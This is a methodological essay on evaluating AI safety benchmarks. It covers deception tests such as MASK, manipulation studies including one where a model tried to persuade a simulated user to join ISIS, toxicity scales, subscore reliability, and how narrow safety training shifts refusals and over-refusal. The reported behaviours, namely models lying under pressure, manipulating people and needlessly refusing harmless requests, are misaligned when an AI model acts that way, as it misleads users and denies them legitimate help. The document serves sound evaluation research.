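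Refusals also make the score harder to interpret. In DecepEval, Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 58.7% to 19.3% when the number of inducements increased from one to four, while its explicit refusal rate rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. DecepEval suggests that combining inducements made the deceptive purpose more obvious. A low score on a test with an obvious deceptive purpose may therefore reflect how readily a model refuses more than how honest it is.

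### Honesty, accuracy and intent

A model that repeats a misconception it has learned is wrong, but it isn't lying. MASK separates these two failures by first pressuring the model to state a falsehood, for example in a press statement, and then using neutral questions about the same fact to establish what the model believes. It counts the statement as a lie if it contradicts that belief, and the belief as inaccurate if it contradicts the facts.

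Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy correlated at 0.87 with the amount of computation used in training, while honesty correlated at −0.60. These two figures limit how accuracy (*a*) and honesty (*h*) can correlate with each other. With *c* for computation, the limits are

r*ac* r*hc* ± √((1 − r*ac*²)(1 − r*hc*²)),

or −0.91 and −0.13. More accurate models therefore tended to be less honest in this pool, and a benchmark that used accuracy as a measure of honesty would tend to rank them the wrong way round.

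The scoring rule may explain part of this result. The honesty score is one minus the share of examples where a model lies, and a model with no consistent belief about a fact can't lie about it. Less capable models probably know fewer of the facts, so they have fewer chances to lose points. Counting only the facts about which a model has a consistent belief would remove this advantage.

MASK doesn't count evasive answers as lies. One of its six prompt types, listed in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), asks the model to generate disinformation, so a strict model can do well on these prompts by refusing. The analysis of eight benchmarks found a separate truthfulness factor, but this doesn't show whether honesty is separable from refusal strictness, because TruthfulQA mostly measures accuracy rather than honesty.

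Measures of deceptive intent and deceptive behaviour agree across models, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on logic puzzles that gave them no explicit reason to deceive. Each puzzle lists who can contact whom, and the model must say whether one person can reach another. The chain of contacts is complete in some puzzles and missing a link in others.

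The intention score compares accuracy on the two kinds of puzzle:

ρ = ln(P(correct | complete chain) / P(correct | broken chain)).

A positive score means a model tends to report connections that don't exist. The behaviour score is the probability that a model gets a long broken chain wrong but correctly answers a shorter question about the same missing link. Wu and colleagues treat the answer to the shorter question as the model's belief. They average both scores over questions with opposite wordings to cancel any tendency to answer "yes" or "no".

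The behaviour score and the size of the intention score had a rank correlation above 0.69, but both depend on errors with broken chains, so some of that correlation follows from how the scores are defined. A model that is right on 90% of both kinds of puzzle has an intention score of 0, and its behaviour score can't exceed 0.10. If its accuracy on broken chains drops to 50%, the intention score rises to ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, and the behaviour score can rise to 0.50. A model that fails to track long lists and answers as if the chain were complete could score high on both without any intent to deceive.

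Wu and colleagues also tested prompts in which the user remarked that a path probably existed. For GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B, the remark pushed the intention score towards false connections but barely affected the behaviour score. The two measures are therefore not interchangeable, even though they correlate across models.

### Manipulation: attempts and effects

A manipulation score can measure how often a model tries to manipulate people or how often it changes their minds. Akbulut and colleagues measured both in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants in the main conditions talked to Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement, while the model pursued a hidden goal such as winning support for the policy. The researchers either instructed the model to use manipulative techniques or gave it only the goal and told it not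 to deceive. A comparison group read cards that favoured one side.

In the policy conversations, a judge model found manipulative cues in 30.3% of responses under the first set of instructions and 8.8% under the second. Yet the two sets did not differ significantly in how often people changed their beliefs or acted on them. In finance and health, explicit instructions to manipulate had a larger effect on some measures of belief, but the researchers didn't count cues in those conversations.

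Cues that appealed to fear or guilt were associated with less change in the intended direction, while cues that disparaged other groups or sowed doubt about a person's surroundings were associated with more. The association with fear appeals may not be causal, since a model may use them when someone resists. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that attempts and effects need separate measurement. Because they tested only one model, they couldn't determine whether models that attempt more manipulation also have larger effects.

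A smaller study, *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026), found closer agreement. Its 120 participants saw responses with different strengths of manipulative framing, and stronger framing went with higher scores on an index of compliance, poorly calibrated trust and emotional reaction. The size of the relationship is uncertain because the paper gives the correlation as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another. The researchers wrote the framing with a method designed to maximise its expected persuasive strength, which made a link with the effects more likely than in a study that only counts cues.

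*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) scores only whether a model tries to persuade, because an argument that fails with one person may work on another. In its simulated conversations, many models argued for harmful acts that they would refuse to help with directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, tried to persuade a simulated user to join ISIS. A model's refusals of direct requests may therefore poorly predict its manipulation score on the same topic.

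### Do manipulation tests agree about models?

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) compared how six models ranked on manipulation in five settings, including bargaining, debate and sales. The average correlation between the rankings in different settings was only 0.055, and four of the ten pairs of settings were negatively correlated. The paper suggests that models don't have a stable propensity to manipulate.

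Differences between the measures could also explain the low correlations. In debates, the score depends on how far a model shifts the jurors' beliefs. In sales, it is the share of misleading or false answers, whether or not the buyer believes them. In a game where players contribute to a common pool, it is how little the model contributes, which is selfish but not necessarily manipulative.

In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) come closest to a crossed design. They ran nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models. Where a test needed a listener or a judge, they used the same model for that role throughout. Eight tests had reliabilities of at least 0.82, so noise is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement between them.

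The five tests of rational persuasion correlated with one another at 0.56 on average. In the three manipulation tests, a model tried to make a listener accept a false claim, give money to a con artist, or say a code word without noticing the trick. The manipulation tests correlated at 0.03 with one another and 0.06 with the rational persuasion tests. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five rational persuasion tests and in the bottom two on all three manipulation tests.

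The heterotrait-monotrait ratio for these two groups is 0.06/√(0.56 × 0.03), or 0.46, far below the usual cut-off of 0.85. But the manipulation tests don't agree well enough to show that they measure a construct at all, so the low ratio doesn't establish that rational persuasion and manipulation are distinct constructs.

Differences in models' willingness to comply explain some of the disagreement between the tests. In the false-claim test, models refused or corrected the claim in 12% to 84% of their paragraphs, depending on the model, and those that did so more often tended to score lower (a rank correlation of −0.81). When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only the paragraphs that supported the false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63%, and the test's average correlation with the others rose from −0.26 to 0.38. The adjusted score may favour cautious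 models if they go along with only the most plausible claims. Even so, a low score on the original test is not evidence that a model is bad at manipulating.

General capability has the opposite effect, because it makes scores on some of the rational tests correlate. Scores on two of them, persuading a listener to eat less meat and persuading a listener to accept a debatable opinion, correlated at 0.56 before the researchers adjusted for capability and at −0.01 afterwards. All the listeners were language models, so the study can't show which models would influence people most.

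### Toxicity as a single scale

Research on toxicity labels has mostly examined whether they describe one property of comments. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, divided hate speech into ten labels, including disrespect, insult, violence and genocide. More than 11,000 people used them to rate 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The researchers combined the ratings with a Rasch model that, like the one in the essay audit, adjusts for each rater's severity:

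ln(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ.

Here pₖ is the probability that a rater chooses level *k* on a label, and θ is how hateful the comment is. The other terms are the difficulty of the label (δ), the rater's reluctance to give high ratings (α) and the extra difficulty of reaching level *k* (τₖ). On every label, raising θ by 1 multiplies the odds of choosing the higher of two adjacent levels by about 2.7. The resulting scale runs from supportive comments to calls for genocide.

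The scores had a reliability of 94%, and all the labels correlated positively, with correlations from 0.31 to 0.93. The highest was between violence and genocide. The labels have much in common, but high reliability doesn't prove that one dimension is enough. Kennedy and colleagues also sampled heavily from comments they expected to be very hateful or supportive. This probably raised the correlations, much as adding deliberately unsafe models to a model pool does.

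Other hate speech researchers have used several constructs. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021), for example, groups its questions under headings such as violence tendency and insult to human dignity. The two approaches may be compatible if the constructs are closely related.

Toxicity sublabels also overlap, but raw percentages can exaggerate how much. In the data for *Detecting Harmful Online Conversational Content towards LGBTQIA+ Individuals* (2022), 95% of insults were also identity attacks, which are hateful comments about who someone is. But 60% of all the toxic comments were identity attacks, and 48% of identity attacks were insults. Among the toxic comments, the two labels correlate at just 0.47.

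Severity may partly explain why the sublabels are related. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), 57% of the comments that raters considered slightly toxic involved an identity attack, compared with 85% of the extremely toxic ones. No later study seems to have directly compared one-dimensional and multidimensional models of these sublabels.

Such a study would also need to use the model as its unit of analysis. In the existing datasets each row is a comment, so a correlation between threats and insults shows that they tend to occur in the same comments, but not that models that write more threats also write more insults. To test that, researchers would have to score responses from many models and average each sublabel by model.

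### A crossed test of all three categories

No study appears to have measured deception, manipulation and toxicity in the same pool of models, using the same set of methods for all three. The study that found a general factor across 37 behaviours covered honesty and manipulation, but it didn't include toxicity and relied on a single judge for all its scores.

A suitable study could prompt each behaviour in three ways. This example uses a model that works for a shop selling heaters:

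| Category | Direct request | Incentive | Ordinary conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Tell a customer that a recalled heater is safe | Earn a bonus for selling the recalled heater | Answer a question about the recalled heater |
| Manipulation | Frighten a customer into buying a safe heater | Earn a bonus for selling an expensive safe heater | Help a customer choose between two safe heaters |
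| Toxicity | Insult a customer who complained | Earn a bonus for ending complaints quickly | Reply to a rude customer |

Each model would get nine scores, with 36 correlations between them. Nine would compare the same category across methods, nine would compare different categories within one method, and 18 would compare different categories across methods. Researchers could then apply Campbell and Fiske's criteria to deception, manipulation and toxicity together.

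The researchers would score deception by comparing the model's responses with its answers to neutral questions about the same facts. To measure manipulation, they would record the manipulative cues in each response and compare the decisions of people who read it with those of people who read only the plain facts. They could rate toxicity on a scale like Kennedy and colleagues', adjusting for each rater's severity. They would need to record refusals separately so that they don't count as honesty or as weak persuasion.

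Two judge models from different developers should rate every response, with a separate call for each category. Correlations between two categories could then use one judge's ratings for the first category and the other judge's ratings for the second, which would reduce halo effects. People should also rate a sample of the responses. The study should include tests of capability, over-refusal and truthfulness.

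If scores for the same category correlate at 0.60 across methods and scores for different categories correlate at 0.30, the study would need about 56 unrelated models for that difference to reach the usual level of statistical significance, assuming the two estimates are independent. MASK tested 30 models, the most of any deception or manipulation study described here, and several of those came from the same families. Testing whether the categories can change separately would require a training experiment, such as one that checks whether fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model dishonest on other tasks.

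## Tracing a failure to a category

The claim "this model fails on privacy" usually rests on one low subscore, which can have several causes. The model may be weak only on privacy or weak in every category, the privacy prompts may be harder than the rest, or the judge may be stricter on privacy than on other categories. Subscores are common. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, counted 363 that report scores for subsets of their items and 91 that don't.

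Suppose a model responds safely to 78% of privacy prompts and 88% of all other prompts, while the average model in the pool scores 85% and 92%. The model is seven points below average on privacy and four points below elsewhere, which leaves three points that could be specific to privacy. With 100 privacy prompts, the standard error of the 78% is about four points, so the three-point gap could easily be due to chance. It could also result from comparing percentages. On the log-odds scale that IRT uses, this model scores 0.73 lower on privacy than on the other categories, and the average model scores 0.71 lower, so almost no gap remains.

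Comparing a model with the pool removes anything that affects all models equally, such as hard prompts or a judge that is strict about privacy. It doesn't remove a judge's reaction to one model's style, such as lower marks for long refusals.

### When a subscore is worth reporting

School and licensing exams have the same problem, because candidates want to know which subjects to study. Haberman (2005), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed a test for whether to report a subscore. On a harm benchmark, the test would compare how well a model's observed privacy subscore and its observed total score each predict its true privacy subscore, which is the average it would get over an unlimited number of similar privacy prompts.

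The measure is the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), which is the share of the prediction error that disappears compared with predicting the pool average for every model. Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, derive both values:

PRMSE of the subscore = reliability of the subscore

PRMSE of the total = ρ² × reliability of the total

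Here ρ is the correlation between the true subscore and the true total. The subscore adds value only if its PRMSE is higher.

Suppose the reliability is 0.70 for the privacy subscore and 0.95 for the total. If ρ is 0.90, the total's PRMSE is 0.81 × 0.95, or 0.77, which is better than the subscore's 0.70. The total is then the better predictor of how a model will handle new privacy prompts, because it draws on many more prompts and the reduction in noise outweighs the loss of focus on privacy. If ρ is 0.75, the total's PRMSE falls to 0.53 and the subscore is the better predictor. The two are equal when ρ is about 0.86.

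This happens in real exams. Sinharay and colleagues analysed a test for future primary school teachers with 30 questions in each of four subjects. The total score predicted candidates' true science scores better than their science subscores did (0.79 against 0.72). Only the mathematics subscore was a better predictor than the total. They cite a survey of 25 exams, 16 of which had no subscore that added value. They also cite simulations in which a subscore needed about 20 items and a noise-corrected correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85 to add value.

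Many harm categories are probably near these limits. MultiJail has about 17 prompts per category in each language, and most of HarmBench's content factors correlate at between 0.65 and 0.85. No one seems to have published results from Haberman's test on a harm benchmark. The nearest equivalent is *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026), which tested 29 models on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of academic knowledge. The exam's eight subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main components of the models' answers, and the researchers advise against treating the subject scores as distinct capabilities. Their simulations indicate that 29 models were enough to reveal clearly distinct abilities, but not small differences.

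A subscore that fails the test may only need more prompts. *Methods for Examining the Psychometric Quality of Subscores* (Wedman and Lyrén, 2015) describes an equivalent index that gives the number of items to add. In the example where ρ is 0.90, a set of 50 privacy prompts would need about 22 more of the same kind to match the total. Merging narrow categories can also help. Wedman and Lyrén report that Haberman found added value in both section scores of the SAT, a US college admission test, but in none of the narrower subtest scores.

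Another option is to combine the subscore and the total in a weighted average. Sinharay and colleagues give the example of a candidate who scored 12 out of 30 in mathematics, far below the average of 19.4, but close to average overall. Her estimated true mathematics score was 13.1 from the subscore alone, 18.3 from the total alone and 14.4 from the weighted average. The weighted average was the most accurate of the three estimates in all four subjects. But in a safety report, it would partly hide a real privacy weakness in a model that does well elsewhere, so the raw score should appear beside it.

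Passing Haberman's test is still only weak evidence of a privacy-specific weakness. Like the correlations between categories, the result depends on the judge and the model pool, and other tests may give a different result. Wedman and Lyrén applied seven methods to a college admission test, using data from at least 40,000 test takers for each version. Almost every subtest score was worth reporting according to some methods, and none was according to others. Sampling error is a further problem with only a few dozen models. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) provides significance tests for the comparison.

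The gap between privacy and the other categories is also less reliable than either score. For two standardised scores with independent errors, the reliability of the difference is

(average reliability − observed correlation) / (1 − observed correlation).

If the privacy score has a reliability of 0.70 and the combined score for the other categories has a reliability of 0.95, the gap between them has a reliability of 0.55 when the true scores correlate at 0.75, and 0.34 when they correlate at 0.90. In the second case, about two thirds of the variation in the gap across models is noise.

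Short tests make this worse. Sinharay and colleagues divided the teachers' exam into three similar forms with ten science questions each. Of the 6,035 candidates in the bottom quarter on the first form, 34% scored above the bottom quarter on the second and 49% on the third. If the first form had decided who took extra science lessons, many of these candidates would have taken them because they were unlucky on a few questions.

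### Splitting a failure into parts

Zhang and colleagues built a statistical model that separates several causes of failure. MultiJail has the same prompts in ten languages, so they could ask whether an unsafe answer in Swahili, for example, came from the AI model, the prompt, the language or something about that prompt in Swahili. Because one dimension dominated their data, they gave each AI model a single general level of robustness. In the notation used earlier for IRT, the probability of a safe response is

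P = σ(aⱼ[(θₘ + δₘₗ) − (bⱼ + γₗ + τⱼₗ)]).

The new terms describe the effect of using language *l* instead of English:

- θₘ is the AI model's robustness in English, and δₘₗ is how much safer or less safe it is in language *l*.
- bⱼ is the prompt's difficulty in English.
- γₗ is the extra difficulty that language *l* adds to every prompt.
- τⱼₗ is the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in language *l*, after accounting for everything else.

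Suppose an AI model with a robustness of 1 receives a prompt with a difficulty of −1 and a discrimination of 1. In English, the chance of a safe response is σ(2), or 88%. In another language, δ is −0.5, γ is 0.5 and the prompt-specific gap τ is 2, so the chance falls to σ(0.5 − 1.5), or 27%. Without τ, the chance would be 73%, so most of the drop comes from this one prompt rather than from the language or the AI model.

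The data alone can't fully distinguish a hard language from a set of prompts that all happen to be hard in that language. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 anchor prompts that behaved similarly across languages and held their τ values close to zero. They also used a statistical assumption that pulls the other τ values towards zero unless the responses clearly support a gap.

Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English, including all 16 Grok configurations, although many people expect AI models to be less safe in languages with little training data. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Correcting for comprehension failures changed its rates by less than one percentage point. The eight Grok configurations without extended reasoning had an average robustness of −0.36, compared with 0.92 for the whole pool, so general weakness explains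 their unsafe answers in Bengali better than the language does.

Harm categories explain little of what remains. Language and harm category together account for only 8.2% of the variance in τ. Among the 100 largest prompt-specific gaps, theft has the highest average (4.02), but largely because of one prompt, which asks how to hot-wire a car without setting off the alarm. At least eight of the 18 theft entries are translations of that prompt. Without those eight, the theft average falls to about 2.1, slightly below the averages for bullying and discrimination.

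Native speakers found that the Bengali version of this prompt asks how to warm up a car. The Thai version has nearly as large a gap, but they didn't list it as a severe mistranslation, so translation errors can't fully explain the gaps. A developer who saw only the category average might collect hundreds of new theft prompts, even though most of the problem comes from one question about cars.

The split does not account for the judge, even though replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge raised GPT-4o-mini's unsafe rate from 6.6% to 9.7%. It is also less useful for AI models from a new developer. When Zhang and colleagues held out all of one developer's models, the average safe rate for each prompt in each language predicted the results better (AUC 0.863) than their full model did (0.834).

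A similar model could separate the causes of a low category score:

P = σ(aⱼ[(θₘ + δₘₕ) − (bⱼ + sₖₕ)]).

Here δₘₕ is how much better or worse model *m* does in harm category *h* than its general robustness predicts, and sₖₕ is how strict judge *k* is in that category. Only a negative δ for privacy would support the claim that the model has a privacy-specific weakness. Researchers would need at least two judges to score the same responses. They would also have to constrain the δ values to average zero across models and across categories, so that these values don't include general robustness or prompt difficulty.

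Unlike a translated prompt, which has a matching original, a privacy prompt has no matching version in another harm category. The data therefore can't show whether privacy is a hard subject or the benchmark's privacy prompts happen to be hard. They can still show whether one model does unusually badly on those prompts, but that result depends on what else is in the comparison. On HarmBench, for example, most differences between developers disappeared after the researchers matched models within each type of request.

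### Agreement on the verdict, disagreement on the reason

A tester could read the failures, or the judge's explanations of them, and sort the failures by cause instead of comparing scores. This works only if judges and people agree on why a response is bad.

Petrova and Burden checked their judge model against people on 50 scenarios, each rated by five people. The judge's scores correlated with the average human scores at 0.84. The judge and the raters also marked which listed good behaviours (pass criteria) and bad behaviours (fail criteria) were present. Petrova and Burden compared the judge's choices with the human majority's using F1, which combines the share of the judge's choices that matched the majority's and the share of the majority's choices that matched the judge's. F1 was 0.69 for pass criteria but 0.11 for fail criteria. If those two shares were equal, about one in nine of the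 judge's fail criteria would match the majority's.

Petrova and Burden suggest that ambiguous criteria, differences in how people and models interpret behaviour, or problems with their annotation interface may explain the low figure. The sample may also have lowered it, since only eight of the 50 scenarios were clear failures. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about using a judge's explanations to assign failures to categories, because the breakdown could be wrong even when the overall failure rate is right.

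Human annotators often disagree too, and percentage agreement can hide it. Two annotators who call almost everything harmful will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's κ corrects for this by dividing agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental health conversations, a judge model agreed with human labels on 78% to 87% of dialogues, but κ was only 0.33 to 0.39. In *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a response was safe. About 55% of the responses were unsafe, so chance agreement was about 51% and κ was roughly 0.63.

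Agreement also differs by category. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, κ between GPT-4o and human annotators was 0.71 for harmful instructions but 0.59 for misinformation. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test of models that answer from retrieved documents, found that each automated judge was more sensitive to some kinds of harm than to others. Changing the judge could therefore change which category looks weakest, although the overall trends in that study were similar under all judges.

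Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, gave annotators a detailed definition of each category, one of them more than 300 lines long. On 392 HarmBench items, three annotators failed to agree unanimously on the user's intent at these rates per 1,000 items:

| Category | Three people | Three language models |
|---|---|---|
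| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Nonviolent crime | 301 | 84 |

Hate speech may look easy to label partly because HarmBench has no such category, so the annotators could probably rule it out for most items. Nonviolent crime ranges from copyright infringement to drug manufacture. Some annotators put a conversation under a related category, such as financial harm, and then didn't also mark it as nonviolent crime, although the instructions allowed both. The language models answered a separate yes-or-no question for each category, which avoids this mistake. Their higher agreement could still partly reflect shared errors.

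The wording of the definition mattered even more. When one language model applied the different definitions of nonviolent crime to the same items, any two sets of labels, including the human ones, disagreed on 209 to 587 items per 1,000. For hate speech, they disagreed on only 3 to 20 items per 1,000. Two companies could therefore report very different rates of nonviolent crime for the same responses.

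### One response, several labels

Annotators can also agree perfectly and still give one response several labels. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) labelled 265,000 pairs of prompts and responses with 19 harm categories. Privacy violations were associated with cybercrime, and economic crime correlated with white-collar crime at 0.55. If each of these last two labels applied to 5% of the pairs, 57% of the pairs with one label would also have the other. A model that gives a few bad answers about embezzlement would then appear to have two weaknesses.

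Most other pairs of categories had low or negative correlations, and Ji and colleagues conclude that their taxonomy distinguishes harms effectively. However, they generated prompts separately for each category, which makes categories less likely to occur together. Negative correlations can also arise because one label excludes another. If every response had exactly one of 19 equally common labels, each pair of labels would correlate at −0.06. Low correlations between labels are therefore weak evidence that the categories are separable in models' scores. Ji and colleagues' own classifier distinguished safe from unsafe pairs with 93% accuracy but identified the exact set of categories only 71.3% of the time, which they attribute to biases in human labelling and overlap between categories.

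In BeaverTails, which has 14 categories, discrimination and hate speech correlate at 0.408. BeaverTails notes that a response with several labels may be no more harmful than a response with one. Adding up failures across categories can therefore count the same response twice and make it look worse than it is.

Many benchmarks assign a category based on the prompt, but the response may cause a different kind of harm. A user might ask for a former partner's address, and the model might withhold it but suggest ways to frighten her. The benchmark would record a privacy failure even though the model protected her privacy. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) found that labels for prompts agreed only weakly with labels for the whole exchange, and that whether a prompt led to harm depended on the model. Berlin and Swanda label the user's intent separately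 from the harmful content in the conversation. In the address example, their labels would show a privacy-related intent but no privacy-related content.

Incident records have the same overlap. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates each incident's severity on 13 kinds of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and an incident can cause several of them. If a chatbot reveals an address and a stalker uses it, the incident could appear under privacy, psychological harm and physical harm. An increase in all three counts could come from the same few incidents. A language model assigns the ratings, and MIT reports that they match expert consensus about as well as two experts' ratings match each other.

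### Writing up a category failure

Before attributing a failure to one category, a tester should take the following steps:

1. Describe the behaviour and give the counts. "Revealed a home address in 12 of 40 responses" is more informative than "failed on privacy". Include the category's definition, the judge and the pass mark.
2. Compare the model with others on the same prompts, then subtract its general advantage or disadvantage in the other categories. Calculate the gap in log-odds as well as percentages, and give a confidence interval.
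3. Apply Haberman's test on the same pool of models. If the total predicts the true subscore better, add prompts, merge the category with a related one or report only the total.
4. Have a judge from another developer score the responses, and ask people to review a sample of passes and failures. They should mark every category that applies to the response, separately from the prompt's category.
5. Leave out one prompt at a time to see whether a few prompts account for the gap. Read those prompts for ambiguity and translation errors.
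6. Repeat the test with new prompts. The lowest of many subscores is likely to be low partly by chance, so the prompts that first revealed the weakness can't confirm it.

A report on an invented model might then read: "The model revealed personal details in response to 26 of 120 requests (22%), compared with an average of 15% for 30 other models. It was also four points worse than average in the other categories. Subtracting those four points leaves a gap of about three points, with a 95% interval from −5 to 10, so the results don't establish a weakness specific to privacy. In 14 of the 26 failures, the response also helped the user stalk someone."

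## Aiming a fix at one category and checking what else moves

Suppose a tester has confirmed that a model does worse on fraud than its other scores predict. The developer's obvious next step is to train it on more fraud requests. This could improve the model's handling of fraud alone, improve several categories at once, or mostly make the model refuse more. Correlations between category scores come from comparing finished models, so the developer can't use them to tell which will happen.

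### Differences between models and changes within one

Let a model's fraud score be *E* + *u* and its privacy score be *E* + *v*. Here *E* is the developer's overall investment in safety, and *u* and *v* are the results of separate work on fraud and privacy. If the three are independent and *u* and *v* vary equally, the correlation between the two scores across models is

var(*E*) / (var(*E*) + var(*u*)).

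If *E* has a variance of 4 and *u* and *v* each have a variance of 1, the correlation between the fraud and privacy scores is 0.80. But extra training on fraud changes only *u*, so the privacy score does not change.

Two categories can also be weakly correlated across models and still move together under training. Suppose a model's fraud and privacy scores each equal its general threshold for refusing, *T*, plus the effect of its company's own rules for that category. If *T* has a variance of 1 and each set of rules has a variance of 4, the correlation is only 0.20, but training that raises *T* by one point still raises both scores by one point. If every company used the same threshold, *T* would not vary and the correlation would be zero, even though both scores would still depend on *T*.

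OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method that rewards the most helpful response that is still safe, instead of making the model choose between fully helping and refusing. A version of GPT-5 trained this way was safer than OpenAI's earlier o3 model in every harm category. Adding both models to a pool would raise all the correlations between categories, but the comparison can't show what training on a single category would have done.

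### Testing one model before and after

An intervention test answers the question directly:

1. Make copies of one model and train one of them on fraud requests with safe responses, leaving out all other harm categories. Train a control copy on the same amount of ordinary material, because any further training can change a model's behaviour.
2. Remove fraud prompts that also belong to another category. A request for help with stealing someone's identity, for example, involves privacy as well.
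3. Test every copy on new prompts from all the categories, and on harmless look-alikes such as those in XSTest and OR-Bench.
4. Repeat the test with privacy as the training category, since fraud training may help with privacy even if privacy training does nothing for fraud.
5. Repeat each training run several times with different random seeds to see how much the results vary by chance.

Here is a hypothetical result of training on fraud:

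| Test | Before | After | Change in log-odds of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud requests: harmful responses | 30% | 10% | +1.35 |
| Privacy requests: harmful responses | 28% | 12% | +1.05 |
| Harmless look-alikes: refusals | 5% | 18% | +1.43 |

The last column assumes that every safe response to a harmful request is a refusal. On that assumption, the model became more likely to refuse all three kinds of request, and by similar amounts. If training had only added 1.35 to the log-odds of refusing anything suspicious, privacy failures would have fallen to 9% and harmless refusals would have risen to 17%. Both figures are close to the results, so the simplest explanation is that the model became stricter overall about what it refuses.

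If the refusal rate on harmless requests had stayed near 5%, the fall in privacy failures would suggest that the model had improved at recognising harm in general. If privacy failures had also stayed near 28%, the training would have worked only on fraud.

Even a rise to 18% doesn't prove that strictness explains the whole improvement, because the model may also have become more discerning. To check, the developer could make another copy stricter without using fraud prompts, until it also refuses 18% of the harmless requests. If that copy also fails on 12% of privacy requests, the fraud training gave no benefit for privacy beyond the added strictness.

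The developer would also have to decide whether the repair was worth making. For every 100 harmful fraud requests and 10,000 harmless look-alikes, the repair would prevent 20 harmful responses and cause 1,300 needless refusals.

### Safety training that leaves categories out

The closest published experiment is in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It started with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had learned to follow instructions but had no safety training. The model gave harmful responses to 92% of 240 HarmBench requests, not counting the copyright items, which were excluded.

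The researchers trained copies of this model on 500 ordinary requests and 500 harmful requests with safe answers. In the "broad" versions, the harmful requests came from many categories. In the "narrow" versions, they were all about harassment or all about illegal acts. Another model had revised the answers to follow one of four written constitutions, based on consequentialism, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics and obedience to humans.

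To keep the held-out categories out of the training data, two judge models screened 700 candidate prompts for each narrow set. They found two harassment prompts with chemical or biological content, which the researchers removed, and no illegal-act prompts with misinformation. These are the shares of harmful responses, averaged over the four constitutions:

| HarmBench category | Before | Broad training | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
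|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 86% | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| Illegal activities | 93% | 7% | 16% | 10% |
| Chemical and biological | 98% | 10% | 39% | 9% |
| Misinformation | 91% | 9% | 27% | 20% |
| Cybercrime | 89% | 12% | 32% | 15% |

A model can become much safer in a category that its safety training left out. Training on harassment alone cut harmful responses about chemical and biological topics by 58 percentage points, two thirds of the improvement from broad training, with results for the four constitutions ranging from 32% to 44%. Training on illegal acts alone cut harmful misinformation by 70 points, 86% of the improvement from broad training, with results ranging from 13% to 29%.

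Models trained on the narrow set of illegal acts did as well on chemical and biological requests as the broad models did, but this is weak evidence of transfer because the categories overlap. One of the chemical and biological prompts asks where to buy party drugs, and the researchers didn't screen the illegal-act data for such topics. Training on the other narrow set, harassment, transferred less, and harassment has less in common with drugs and weapons.

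More than a habit of refusing carried over from the harassment training. Del Pinal and colleagues asked the models whether they endorsed various ethical statements. The model trained on duty-based answers to harassment requests agreed with 96% of the duty-based statements, up from 63% before training. The model trained on consequentialist answers to the same requests agreed with 32% of them. The models may have learned a general outlook, or just the vocabulary of the revised answers.

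Repairing a commercial model may not produce the same transfer, for two reasons. The Mistral model complied with almost everything, so its first 500 safe answers may mainly have taught it to refuse at all. A deployed model already refuses most harmful requests, and its remaining failures may have more specific causes. The evaluation also contained no harmless requests that look dangerous, so some of the improvement could come from indiscriminate refusal. The 500 ordinary requests in the training data probably limited this, but they were not chosen to look dangerous.

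Data on categories that are underrepresented in training, rather than omitted entirely, suggest that coverage still matters. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) sorted training and test prompts into harm categories and pooled the results for three models. After standard training on pairs of better and worse responses, harmful response rates were 29.7% in categories that made up less than 5% of the training data and 16.5% in the others. Economic harm made up 3.4% of the training prompts and had a harmful response rate of 32.6%, while physical harm made up 12.2% and had a rate of 8.3%.

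Some of that gap could exist because the less common categories were harder to begin with. Training in stages lowered both pooled rates by about three quarters, to 7.5% and 4.4%, but the poorly covered categories remained weaker.

Two studies of over-refusal help explain why safety training affects prompts it wasn't aimed at. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found that harmful prompts affect a model in similar ways during training, so learning to refuse some makes it more likely to refuse the rest. The model also becomes more likely to refuse harmless prompts that sound harmful, and this over-refusal appeared early in training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traced many needless refusals to the harmless parts of harmful training requests, such as an ordinary event or a plea for help. When the researchers reworded these parts to be less like the training requests, models refused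 them less often.

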